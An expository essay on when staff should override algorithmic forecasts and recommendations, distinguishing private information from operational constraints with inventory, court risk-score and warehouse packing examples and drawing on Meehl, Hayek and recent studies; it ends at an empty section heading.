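# When employees should override an algorithm: private information and operational constraints

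## Recommendations, overrides and the case for following the model

Many organisations give staff an algorithm's prediction or recommendation and leave the final decision to them. Supermarket managers receive order quantities from replenishment software. Judges in parts of the United States receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. An override is a decision to change or replace what the algorithm predicted or recommended. Whether overrides help is a question for operations researchers, psychologists, economists and lawyers. The question predates the software, since psychologists were already arguing in the 1940s over whether a formula or an experienced clinician better predicts what a patient will do.

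Suppose a supermarket manager's ordering screen shows a forecast of 120 bottles of lemonade for the week and suggests ordering eight cases of twelve. She can change either number. Such decisions are ordinary. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 item-store combinations in five shops of one chain, where managers consistently changed the automated advice by moving orders from peak days to quieter ones.

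### From forecast to order

The 120 bottles are a prediction, the model's estimate of an unknown outcome. The eight cases are a recommendation, which is an action that the system proposes based on the prediction, an objective and some assumed limits. The decision is the order that the manager finally sends to the supplier.

Suppose each bottle sold earns $3, each bottle left at the end of the week costs $1 to keep, and weekly demand follows a bell curve around 120 bottles with a standard deviation of 30. A standard inventory formula divides the margin by the margin plus the holding cost, 3/(3+1) = 0.75, and sets a stock target that covers demand in 75% of weeks, which is about 140 bottles. The stock record shows 44 in the shop, so the order is 96 bottles, or eight cases. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind, with an allowance for delivery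 time.

The order therefore depends on several things outside the forecast. If an unsold bottle cost $3 instead of $1, the target would drop to 120 even though the forecast stayed the same. Similarly, when a risk tool gives a court a probability, say 35%, somebody has to choose whether that counts as high risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) treats the choice of threshold as a normative matter that predictive accuracy cannot settle. It adds that the judge may then weigh aims outside the prediction, such as deterrence or retribution.

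An employee can override either the forecast or the recommendation based on it. The manager might know of a street festival and raise the forecast to 180, in which case the formula raises the target to 200 and the order to thirteen cases. Or she might keep the forecast but cut the order to five cases because the storeroom can't hold more. When a tool supplies only a score, as many court tools do, the two kinds of override are hard for an observer to tell apart. A judge who releases a high-scoring defendant may doubt the score, or may accept it and still think detention is wrong.

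Baek and colleagues compared the two points of entry, though with a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) doing the overriding. Over 1,320 test problems, the plain formula scored 0.445 on a normalised profit scale. The score was 0.501 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash estimated demand and the other unknowns and the formula then computed the order, and 0.538 when Gemini received the formula's order and could change it. At least for this language model, adjusting the order worked better than estimating the inputs.

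Discretion, the authority to override, comes in degrees. In a classroom experiment in the same study, participants set every order themselves under two of the arrangements. Under the third, the language model placed the orders and participants could only offer strategic guidance every four periods.

Adherence is how closely the final decision follows the system's output. It doesn't measure trust or influence, since a manager who would have ordered eight cases anyway adheres perfectly to a recommendation of eight.

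### Why following the model is the default

Evidence for following the forecast goes back to a study of parole in the 1920s, which Recht (2025) describes as the earliest in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors for men who came before the Illinois Parole Board, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1, added up the scores, and compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists called a man unlikely to violate parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, while Burgess's sum was right 86% of the time. For men marked as likely violators, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the sum 51%. The sum also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

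The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered a dozen more such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and concluded that the statistical method would never do worse than the clinician. He limited the claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and to comparisons in which both had the same data. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in *Science* in 1989. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis on human health and behaviour published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average.

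By Recht's account of the 136 comparisons, the mechanical method beat the clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6%. In a second meta-analysis of 48 comparisons, published by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, the formula did better in 52%, the two tied in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%. Formulas therefore usually match or beat people, and a formula that only ties is usually cheaper than an expert.

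Why should this be so? Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Everyone agrees to judge a forecaster by the average

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for case $i$, $y_i$ is what happened and $S$ is the score for that pair. Now sort the cases into groups with identical recorded data. Within a group nothing on record separates one case from another, so the best available policy is a single prediction for all of them, and the best single prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. That is a statistical rule.

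Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Over 100 Fridays, a rule that always predicts "goes" will be right about 90 times. Someone with the same record who picks ten Fridays for Glotz to stay in can expect to be right on 81 of the other ninety and one of the ten, or 82 in total. The argument assumes that the future resembles the past, as Recht states, and this may not hold for lemonade in a heatwave.

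Those older studies compared people with formulas. The manager can see the formula's answer, which helps up to a point. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

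The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study that shared an interface, a participant pool and an AI accuracy of 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so their changes lowered accuracy below the AI's own 73%. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. A proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves on it, but the experiments did not isolate this effect.

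An employee who knows only that the model has the better record should therefore leave its output alone.

### What an average leaves open

One Friday, Professor Glotz has a broken leg. The table still gives 90%, but anyone who has seen the cast puts the chance near zero. The derivation above doesn't count against that person's estimate, because it held the data fixed and the cast is new data.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as $f(X)$, where $X$ is the set of recorded characteristics, and the human's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. $U$ stands for relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't have, and $\varepsilon$ for noise, such as fatigue, a defendant's demeanour, or any vivid but uninformative detail. In the lemonade example, $U$ might be the street festival, and $\varepsilon$ the memory of a customer who complained last week about an empty shelf. The manager thinks of both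 at once. The long record of comparisons suggests that, over many cases, noise and the way people combine the facts they have tend to cancel whatever they gain from $U$. But $U$ may still be useful in a case where it is large.

Meehl accepted that a fact like the broken leg can justify overriding a formula, but he replied that a clinician who spots such exceptions should have them scored like any other predictions. This seems right, and it means the manager's overrides should be judged on the lines where she makes them. Suppose she would miss by 25 bottles on a typical line if she forecast all 1,000 lines in the shop herself, while the model misses by 20. Suppose also that on the twenty lines where she has local news, she misses by 30 and the model misses by 60. The first comparison is a reason not to let her forecast the whole shop, but only the second bears on her overrides, and studies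 that average over every case do not report it.

A model can have a better record than unaided judgement and still not be good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They also find that direct comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results. Experiments leave out much of what a judge would see in court, and court records do not show what a detained defendant would have done if released.

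People who make the final decision sometimes improve on a system's recommendations. In the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, 69 participants managed a simulated inventory built on real demand data. The formula scored 0.376 alone and 0.466 when participants could change its orders. Combined with a language model, it scored 0.482 alone and 0.534 when participants made the final decision. Participants appear to have intervened where the automated reasoning failed, for instance when it missed that a shipment had been lost. They were students playing a game with three products, and the plain formula assumed steady demand, which left room for improvement. Still, the result counts against any claim that human changes must make performance worse.

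### Two reasons and four premises

The manager has two different grounds for overriding the algorithm's recommendation. The first is that the prediction may be wrong because it leaves something out, such as a festival that will draw a crowd but does not appear in the sales history. Her knowledge of the festival is private information, meaning predictive knowledge that she has and the algorithm does not take into account. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* starts from the possibility that people sometimes have such knowledge even where algorithms predict better on average.

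A recommended action may also be unsuited to the circumstances even when the prediction behind it is sound. For example, a model may correctly predict demand for 120 units when the storeroom holds only five cases. An operational constraint is a limit or cost of this kind that the recommendation leaves out. Packing workers at Alibaba have faced such constraints with the boxes an algorithm assigned to them. The supermarket managers in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* seem to have been responding partly to such a cost, since the automated system ignored the work of handling goods in the store.

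It helps to distinguish private information from operational constraints because they require changes in different places. A manager with a full storeroom could get her five cases by entering a forecast of 84. But the forecast would then be false, and anyone who used it to plan shelf space or next week's buying would inherit the error.

The argument for an informed override, in its plainest form, has four premises:

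1. The person knows something predictive that the model does not use.
2. They can judge which way it should move the prediction, and roughly how far.
3. They act on that knowledge and not on another motive.
4. The expected gain from the change exceeds the cost of deviating.

If all four conditions hold, overriding is the better choice in that case, whatever the model's average record. For an operational constraint, the first two conditions become that the person knows of a limit or cost the recommendation leaves out, and can judge how it should change the action. The third condition is needed because a manager whose bosses notice empty shelves but never notice waste has a reason to order thirteen cases in any week, even without a festival.

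The fourth premise can be put in dollars. If the festival does lift average demand to 180, thirteen cases bring in about $87 more expected profit that week than eight. If it makes no difference and average demand stays at 120, thirteen cases bring in about $42 less. Let $q$ be the chance that the festival has its effect and $c$ the cost of deviating, such as the time it takes to check the date and rework the order. Ordering thirteen cases beats ordering eight when

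$$87q - 42(1-q) > c.$$

She needs to be only about 33% sure if $c$ is zero, and a little over 36% sure if it is $5. The threshold is low because unsold lemonade keeps. She would need to be much surer with fresh fish, because leftovers would be worthless.

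## Private information that the model does not use

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong put a number on private information, such as the manager's news of the festival, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They treat the outcome $Y$, here the week's demand, as a function of three things:

$$Y = h(X, U, \eta).$$

$X$ stands for the public features, such as past sales and price, which both the person and the algorithm have. $U$ stands for the private features, which only the person has. The last term, $\eta$, is noise, meaning the part of demand that nobody could have foreseen. The algorithm makes its prediction $a(X)$ from the public features alone, and the impact of the private information is

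$$v = E[Y] - a(X).$$

Here $E[Y]$ is demand averaged over the noise, with both sets of features at their actual values. For the festival, $v$ is 180 − 120 = 60 bottles.

$v$ does not depend on what the manager believes. It is still 60 if she thinks the festival is worth 100 extra bottles or forgets about it altogether. The experiments that accompany the formula examine how well people use useful information, which is a separate matter from whether they have it.

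One complication is that $v$ can differ from zero even when the manager knows nothing special. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, compare the best decision given both $X$ and $U$ with the best decision given $X$ alone. The same comparison splits $v$ into two parts:

$$v = \underbrace{E[Y \mid X, U] - E[Y \mid X]}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{E[Y \mid X] - a(X)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

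The information part is what knowing $U$ adds to the best possible forecast from the public features. The model error is the difference between that best forecast and the software's forecast. If the software's forecast is always ten bottles too low, $v$ is 10 even in a week when nothing unusual happens. Correcting this error may well be worth the manager's time, but her advantage then comes from skill, and a better model would remove it.

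### The broken leg and the man on the spot

Meehl's 1954 book, which includes the example of the professor who breaks a leg, came out of a dispute over whether group statistics apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a group in which 80% reoffend does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport held that the delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of his own life, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict perfectly whether he would reoffend. By Recht's account, Meehl agreed that every case is unique but ended up closer to the statisticians.

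With the broken-leg example, Meehl conceded much less to clinical judgment than Allport wanted, because it takes no theory of a man's personality to see that a cast will change his plans for Friday evening. Meehl credited clinicians with a talent for "noticing the unusual" that the statistical techniques of his time lacked, but he worried about how often they would wrongly think they had noticed it.

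Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 Fridays out of 100, and on four of the ten Fridays he stays in, he has a leg in a cast. The table always predicts that he goes, so it is right 90 times. An observer who predicts the same except when he sees a cast is right 94 times. Now suppose the observer also predicts that Glotz will stay in on six other Fridays, based on hunches that carry no information. Glotz will go on five or six of them, and the observer's total will fall to about 89, below the table's 90. Meehl therefore demanded that the exceptions be scored. At the end of the book, he added that a clinician who does worse than the table even on those occasions should be ignored.

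Nine years earlier, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) had given the exceptions a much larger role in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which disputed the idea that a central board could plan an economy. He argued that much of the knowledge such a board would need is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, the estate agent who lives off temporary opportunities, and anyone who knows of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. He distinguished this from scientific knowledge of general rules, where he accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might be in the best position.

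Hayek argues that statistics cannot capture such knowledge because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. For example, a stock record might list 44 bottles without showing that a dozen have labels too faded to sell. He concludes that decisions that depend on such facts should be left to the "man on the spot".

Hayek thought that the man on the spot also needs information from outside, and that prices supply it in condensed form. A firm that uses tin, for example, can economise on it without learning why it has become scarce. A demand forecast similarly condenses more sales history than a shop manager could read, so Hayek's argument is a poor basis for ignoring the forecast. The argument also does not establish that a particular manager knows anything useful in a particular week. Some of his examples, such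 as a half-idle machine, concern what a firm can do rather than what will happen, so they are closer to operational constraints.

Meehl wanted to count how often people's guesses came true when they made exceptions to the formula. This is compatible with Hayek's view that the important facts can't be counted, because a guess can be scored without writing down the facts behind it.

### Information, skill and belief

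A manager who disagrees with a forecast may be in any of several positions, and they are easy to confuse.

An employee may have data that the model never receives. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, give two reasons. First, some records are not electronic, such as parts of a patient's history or the illnesses that run in the family. Second, researchers have long accepted that they cannot collect every relevant variable in social settings. A judge, for example, learns things from the trial and from dealing with the defendant that no risk score includes.

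The model may also have access to the data but not use them. The chain's promotions calendar, for example, could be in the same database as the sales history without being an input to the forecast. The abstract by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong refers to information that an algorithm cannot access. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, use the broader phrase "unused by the algorithm", which is better here because a manager who remembers the promotion improves the forecast just as much whether the calendar is in the database or pinned to the wall. The calendar's location does matter to whoever maintains the model, because a column already in the database is easy to add as an input. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a method for measuring whether human and AI decisions each contain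 information that the other does not use.

A manager can also beat the model by making better use of the same data. Suppose the model adds one amount for hot weather and another for a bank holiday, but the manager has noticed that lemonade sales on a hot bank holiday far exceed the sum. She has a better formula but no extra facts, so her advantage belongs under model error in the equation above. Such cases exist, but people should be slow to assume they are in one. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which the humans were the ones who wrongly assumed straight-line relationships.

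Finally, she may hold a belief that doesn't help predict sales. If a regular customer tells her every week that it's going to be a busy week, his remark adds nothing to what the public features already imply about sales, so $E[Y \mid X, U] = E[Y \mid X]$ and the information part of $v$ is zero. The remark is not private information, even though the model has no access to it and the manager may find it convincing.

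### Rain in the forecast, a closed road outside it

Even a true and predictive fact gives no reason to override if the prediction already reflects it. For example, a shop might sell 150 bottles of lemonade in a dry week and 100 in a wet one. Its ordering software uses the weather service's forecast of a 60% chance of a wet week, and predicts sales of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120 bottles. The manager hears the same forecast on the radio and cuts the figure to 95. Rain does reduce sales, but the model has already subtracted 30 bottles for it, so by subtracting another 25 she is counting the same forecast twice.

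Another manager, also looking at a forecast of 120, has a letter from the council saying that the road to the shop will be closed all week. Based on previous closures, she expects to sell about 80. The software has no data on roadworks, so her $v$ is −40. The closure justifies a change because the model's inputs do not include it, even though it is no more certain than the rain and no more obviously related to lemonade.

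Many real cases fall between the two. If the weather service revises the chance of rain to 90% after the software has run, the revision is the only information a manager who hears the update can add. The right forecast becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105, so the update lowers the forecast by 15 bottles.

The model's average can also reflect events that its data does not record. Suppose the council closes the road one week in ten. The sales history includes those weeks but does not label them, so the model's forecast of 120 bottles averages sales of 80 when the road is closed and about 124 when it is open. A manager who knows that the road will be open should therefore add about four bottles. Over all the weeks with the same recorded data, these small additions and the occasional cut of 40 sum to zero. The same is true of corrections based on any private information, provided the model makes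 the best use of its inputs. If a manager's corrections are right and always upward, the model has a fault, even if she attributes the corrections to local news.

The same reasoning applies when the machine is the adviser. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect of AI assistance partly to the value of what the AI's information adds to the person's own. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) describes simulations in which a "human" and a "machine" each learned a linear regression from their own set of features. The more features they shared, the less they gained from combining their judgements on a single case.

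Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors studied radiologists who worked with AI predictions. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the correlation between the two. If a doctor sees a shadow on a scan and the AI gives the same scan a high score, that score largely reflects the same shadow, so a doctor who treats it as independent evidence counts the shadow twice.

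To avoid the mistake, employees need to know something about the model's inputs. The manager with the radio understood the demand for lemonade, but she didn't know that the software already accounted for the weather.

### Whether a better model removes the reason

Vendors often replace models, and each new one tends to predict better than the last, but private information can remain a reason to override them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a model of human-AI teamwork that rests on "information and capability asymmetry", and confusing the two can make private information seem like a temporary reason. A more capable model makes better use of $X$, which shrinks the model error in the equation for $v$. The information part, $E[Y \mid X, U] - E[Y \mid X]$, does not contain $a(X)$, so using the existing inputs better cannot change it.

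Glotz's case shows how strict this limit is. One of the scores Recht uses is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 0 or 1. Lower is better. The best forecast from the table is 0.9 every Friday, which scores 0.09 on average. An observer who says 0 on the four Fridays with a cast and 0.94 on the rest scores about 0.056. A model trained on the same table can't average better than 0.09, however large it is or however long it trains.

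Bordt and von Luxburg prove a related result for a machine that has to learn, by trial and error, how to advise a person. The machine picks from $N_1$ rules for turning its data into advice. The person then chooses between two actions by applying one fixed rule to the advice and their own private information. If the two had the same information and understood each other fully, they could keep their total shortfall against the best available rules over $T$ rounds to $\sqrt{4T \ln N_1}$. With private information, the worst-case shortfall is at least proportional to $\sqrt{T N_1}$. Going from 100 candidate rules to 10,000 multiplies the first figure by about 1.4 and the second by ten. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so extra computing power cannot bring the worst-case shortfall below it. Bordt and von Luxburg also describe kinds of problem in which learning is much easier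 than in this worst case.

Data that let the model infer the missing fact can remove the manager's advantage. Suppose the chain starts to feed the delivery vans' routes into the forecast. The vans have begun to avoid the street, and when they avoid a street, the road is closed nine times out of ten. The model now predicts 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 124, or about 84 bottles, even though nobody has entered the roadworks into the software. The manager's letter now improves the forecast by only about four bottles, down from 40.

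Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect this to happen on a large scale. They separate two effects of powerful AI: it increases the capacity to process information, and it converts local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy. Only the second effect changes the information part of $v$. Their example is a shopkeeper who once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. A company like Walmart can now reverse that advantage by analysing detailed till data centrally. They also mention digitised archives and systems that learn an expert's rules of thumb from transcripts or eye-tracking.

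Others think Hayek's point still holds. In a statement that Cafe Hayek (2026) reproduces from the *Wall Street Journal*, the AI company Thinking Machines cites him to argue that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because useful knowledge is local, fleeting and held by the people who acquired it at work. The company argues that gathering this knowledge for a central AI meets the same difficulty.

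The disagreement is probably too general to settle, because the answer depends on the fact in question. A taste for peppermint ice cream lasts for years and shows up in the data with every purchase. A road closure shows up too, but mostly after it begins, whereas the manager had her letter the week before, when she could still change the order. The model also needs past closures to learn from. A one-off event that only one person knows about in advance is the hardest kind of fact to infer from other data, and a model given the council's letters and the staff's messages would detect it more directly than a model with better statistics.

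Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a machine may also have private information, such as a patient's genome, which no doctor could read through. Even when a person and an algorithm examine the same image, they may not have the same information, since algorithms can detect fine patterns that the human eye misses.

### Hard cases

**An interviewer's impression.** A hiring model uses test scores and work history to give an applicant a 70% chance of doing well in the job, but the interviewer is unimpressed. The impression is private information only if applicants with the same record who fail to impress this interviewer succeed at a different rate. If 70% of them still do well, the impression adds nothing to the model's prediction. If 60% do, it is informative but may not change the decision. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring example, a firm should hire whenever the chance of success exceeds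 the cost of hiring as a share of the benefit. If that share is 0.5, the firm should still hire an applicant with a 60% chance, and the impression changes the decision only if it lowers the chance below 50%.

The value of an interviewer's impression depends on where it came from. If an applicant can't explain a project listed on her own CV, the interviewer has learned something new. But if she seemed dull because she lacked the polish of an expensive university, the interviewer may have learned only what the CV already showed. Interviewers often can't tell which. Someone who forecasts poorly can still observe well, however, so a middle course is to use their observations as data for the formula. Meehl's own scheme allowed a clinician to do this with a patient's expression or behaviour.

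**A surgeon's view of an unusual patient.** The model estimates a 5% risk of a complication, and the surgeon says that this patient isn't like the others. If she means that the patient mentioned a family bleeding disorder that nobody recorded, she has information the model lacks, and this is a broken-leg case. But she may mean that the recorded combination of conditions is rare, in which case the model has the same information. She may still judge the risk better, because the model's training data included few such patients, but she would need evidence that she is more accurate in such cases.

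Knowing only that a case is rare doesn't tell her whether to raise or lower the 5%. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued in 1952, in a passage Recht quotes, that if each patient really is unique, past patients are no guide for the clinician either. Her sense that the case is different is a good reason to distrust the number and look for more facts, but it is a reason to replace the number only if she can name a fact or show that she has been right about such patients before.

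A fashion buyer orders coats in spring for the following winter and feels that green will be in fashion. She can't fully explain why, but the definition of private information doesn't require her to, since it concerns only what the information predicts. Hayek wrote in a 1952 book that a merchant's special knowledge is mostly of particular circumstances, or else "a technique of ascertaining those circumstances" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3803*, 2022). The buyer who has spent a month in showrooms has such a technique. It is a skill, but it gives her facts that last year's sales data cannot contain.

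The buyer's advantage over the model doesn't last long. Once the first green coats reach the shops, two or three weeks of sales data will reflect most of what she sensed, so an override that made sense in April may count the same information twice by October. If her feeling came from a magazine that every buyer reads, and the model uses data on online searches, she may never have had an advantage.

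**A feature that the law excludes.** Suppose a law forbids a lender to consider an applicant's marital status, and the lender has removed it from the credit model, but the loan officer can see the applicant's wedding ring. If marital status predicts repayment beyond everything else in the application, the ring gives the officer private information, because it has predictive value and the model does not use it. The effect may be smaller than the officer thinks, because a model can partly reconstruct the excluded feature from correlated data such as a joint bank account, just as the van routes revealed the closed road.

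An override on this ground would be wrong even if it made the prediction more accurate, because the law restricts the lender's decision and the officer's override is part of that decision. By acting on the ring, the officer would reintroduce a factor that the lender removed from the software. An employee therefore has to ask whether she may use a private fact before she asks how useful it is.

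## Constraints that the recommendation ignores

Operational constraints affect the recommended action but not the prediction, whereas the festival, the closed road and the wedding ring all bear on whether a prediction is right.

Let $p$ be the prediction, $d$ an action such as an order of a given size, and $R(d,p)$ what the action brings in if the prediction is right. The system chooses from the set $\hat F$ of actions that it treats as feasible, at the costs $\hat k$ in its records:

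$$\hat d = \arg\max_{d \in \hat F}\,[R(d,p) - \hat k(d)].$$

Here "arg max" means the action that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The action that would work out best in practice is

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in F}\,[R(d,p) - k(d)],$$

where $F$ is the set of actions that staff can really carry out and $k$ is what those actions really cost. The prediction is the same in both lines. There is an operational constraint when $\hat F$ contains an action that $F$ does not, or when an action's true cost is higher than its recorded one.

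Many constraints make no difference to the decision. A limit of 300 units is irrelevant in a week when the system recommends 250. If a haulier starts adding a flat £20 to every delivery, the best order size stays the same unless ordering nothing becomes the better choice, because the charge reduces the profit on every order equally. A new charge of £2 a case can change the best order size because it adds more to the cost of large orders than small ones. As with the rain forecast, a manager who trims an order for lack of shelf space when the software has already done so counts the same constraint twice.

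A broken freezer is an operational constraint rather than private information, even if only the manager knows about it, because knowing about it doesn't help her predict how much customers will want to buy.

### Hard limits, soft costs and convenience

Suppose an algorithm recommends that a warehouse worker pack six items in a medium box. If one is a lamp too long for the box, she faces a hard limit, and the recommended action is not in $F$. If all six fit only after four minutes of rearranging, she faces a soft cost. She can still use the medium box, and whether she should take a large one depends on whether four minutes of her time are worth more than the extra cardboard. If the items fit easily and she takes the large box because it is nearer, her reason is convenience, which changes neither $F$ nor $k$.

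Many limits that people describe as hard can be exceeded with enough money or effort. A storeroom that "holds 300" may hold more if someone clears the back aisle or rents a trailer, so it helps to ask what would make the recommended action possible. Other limits are fixed, such as the legal maximum on a driver's hours at the wheel.

Soft costs are harder to distinguish from convenience, because the distinction depends on whose costs the objective should count. A packer who avoids lifting heavy boxes from the floor may seem to be acting for her own convenience, and the strain won't show up in the firm's accounts until she hurts her back. If the firm cares about injuries, or about how fast she works in the last hour of a shift, the strain is a soft cost that the software has left out. Choosing a box because it is nearer is only a convenience, unless the steps saved add up to a meaningful amount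 over a day.

### A cold store for 300 units

A shop's software correctly forecasts that customers will want 480 bottles of fresh juice this week. It recommends a single delivery of 480 on Monday, but the shop's cold storage holds only 300. The shop earns £2 on each bottle, buying it for £3 and selling it for £5. A second delivery later in the week would cost £150.

If the manager follows the recommendation, 180 bottles spoil in the corridor. She earns £600 on the other 300 and loses £540 on the spoiled ones, which leaves £60. Cutting the order to 300 is feasible and earns £600. But she could also take 300 on Monday and 180 on Thursday, and earn 480 × £2 − £150 = £810.

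Cutting the order is therefore £540 better than following the recommendation and £210 worse than splitting the delivery. The constraint justifies departing from the recommendation, but it doesn't justify every departure. The manager may never notice the £210 loss, because the till doesn't record customers who find an empty shelf on Friday. The sales record will show 300 bottles sold, and unless the software corrects for weeks when the shop ran out, next month's forecast will be too low.

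If the software considered only the size of a single order, the split delivery may not have been among its options. So $F$ can lack some of the actions in $\hat F$ and contain others that nobody entered. Someone who knows why a recommendation won't work also needs to know the alternatives. For example, if a refrigerated trailer costs £100 for the week, renting one is £50 better than making the second delivery.

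The forecast is still useful after the manager rejects the recommendation, because she needs it to choose between cutting the order and splitting it into two deliveries. A second delivery pays for itself when $2(p - 300) > 150$, that is, when the forecast $p$ is above 375. She should therefore cut the order if the forecast is 360 and split it if the forecast is 480. This is another reason not to enter a false forecast to get a smaller order.

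Real managers also seem to recognise costs that the software omits, but they don't always find the best response. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examines how supermarket managers' changes to automated order advice varied with features such as shelf space, product variety and case size relative to average demand. The regressions suggest that managers improved on the system by accounting for both handling work and the extra sales that come from better-stocked shelves. The researchers then built a rule that adjusted the automated orders by learning from the managers' changes. It outperformed the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly while holding about as many days of stock.

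### Switching boxes at Alibaba

The best-documented case of workers changing a recommended action comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied an algorithm that specifies which items packers should put in which box, and in what order (*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, 2022). Such algorithms focus on volume utilisation, the share of the box that the goods fill. Nine litres of goods fill 90% of a ten-litre box but only 60% of a fifteen-litre one, so the algorithm favours the smaller box if it calculates that everything will fit.

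That calculation can overestimate or underestimate the space an order needs. Packing software may treat each item as the smallest rectangular block that encloses it. A winter coat can be squashed to much less than its block, and a glass vase may need padding that the block doesn't include. Even when the items can fit, the right arrangement can be very hard to find by hand. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, mentions that workers might not pack orders as prescribed when they contain many items or unusual shapes.

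Packers departed from the prescription on 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues propose two mechanisms and report that each produces a different type of deviation. "Information deviations" occur when a worker has more information than the algorithm and so has a better solution. "Complexity deviations" come from a worker's "aversion, inability, or discretion to precisely implement" the prescription. Because the categories are defined by cause, the same visible act, such as reaching for a larger box, could belong to either.

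Neither category is the same as an operational constraint. Some imaginary packages make this easier to see:

| What the packer finds | Type of deviation | Kind of constraint | Is another box better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is longer than its record, so the box will not close | Information | Hard limit | Yes |
| The coats squash, so a smaller box will do | Information | None, but an option that the algorithm missed | Yes |
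| The items fit in theory, but she cannot find the arrangement | Complexity (inability) | Hard limit for this packer | Yes, until someone shows her how |
| The items fit after four minutes of rearranging | Complexity | Soft cost | Only if four minutes cost more than the larger box |
| The items fit easily, but she dislikes taking orders from a screen | Complexity (aversion) | None | No |

The worker's better knowledge supports the first two departures. Her inability to carry out the recommendation supports the third, even though the algorithm is better than she is at working out how the items could fit. An arrangement that most packers can't manage at normal speed is a poor recommendation, however good it is in theory. Aversion alone doesn't support a departure. The word "discretion" in the definition of complexity deviations doesn't settle whether they are justified, because a worker can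 use discretion for good or bad reasons.

It is easy to confuse aversion to an algorithm with a practical need to override it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, cites the work of Sun and colleagues as an example of reducing algorithm aversion by improving the algorithm. That description fits the packer who resents the algorithm, but not the one with the long lamp, who might trust it completely and still have to fetch another box.

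The 5.8% were usually switches to a larger box, according to a summary of the same study that lists its authors in a different order, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Larger boxes increase material costs and environmental harm. Sun and colleagues also found that deviations increased packing time and reduced efficiency. If most deviations had been improvements by well-informed packers, we would expect smaller boxes or quicker work, so complexity was probably the more common cause.

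The longer packing times do not show, though, that the packers should have obeyed. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a packer who has to judge which box a set of products needs. When a set is close to the boundary between two sizes, the packer may be unsure, take time to check, and still choose a box that is too small. The packer then has to put the leftover products in a second box or repack everything in a larger one, and the extra work can turn a plan that looked optimal into a very bad one.

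In that sequence, much of the lost time goes on trying the box the screen recommended and then unpacking it. A packer who had seen at once that the medium box was too small and gone straight to the large one would have lost little. Awkward orders also tend to take longer in any box and to prompt more switches, so a simple comparison of packing times would exaggerate how much time a switch adds. It is more useful to compare a switch with what would have happened to the same package if the worker had persisted with the recommended box, which would never have worked for the long lamp.

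### An algorithm that expects the switch

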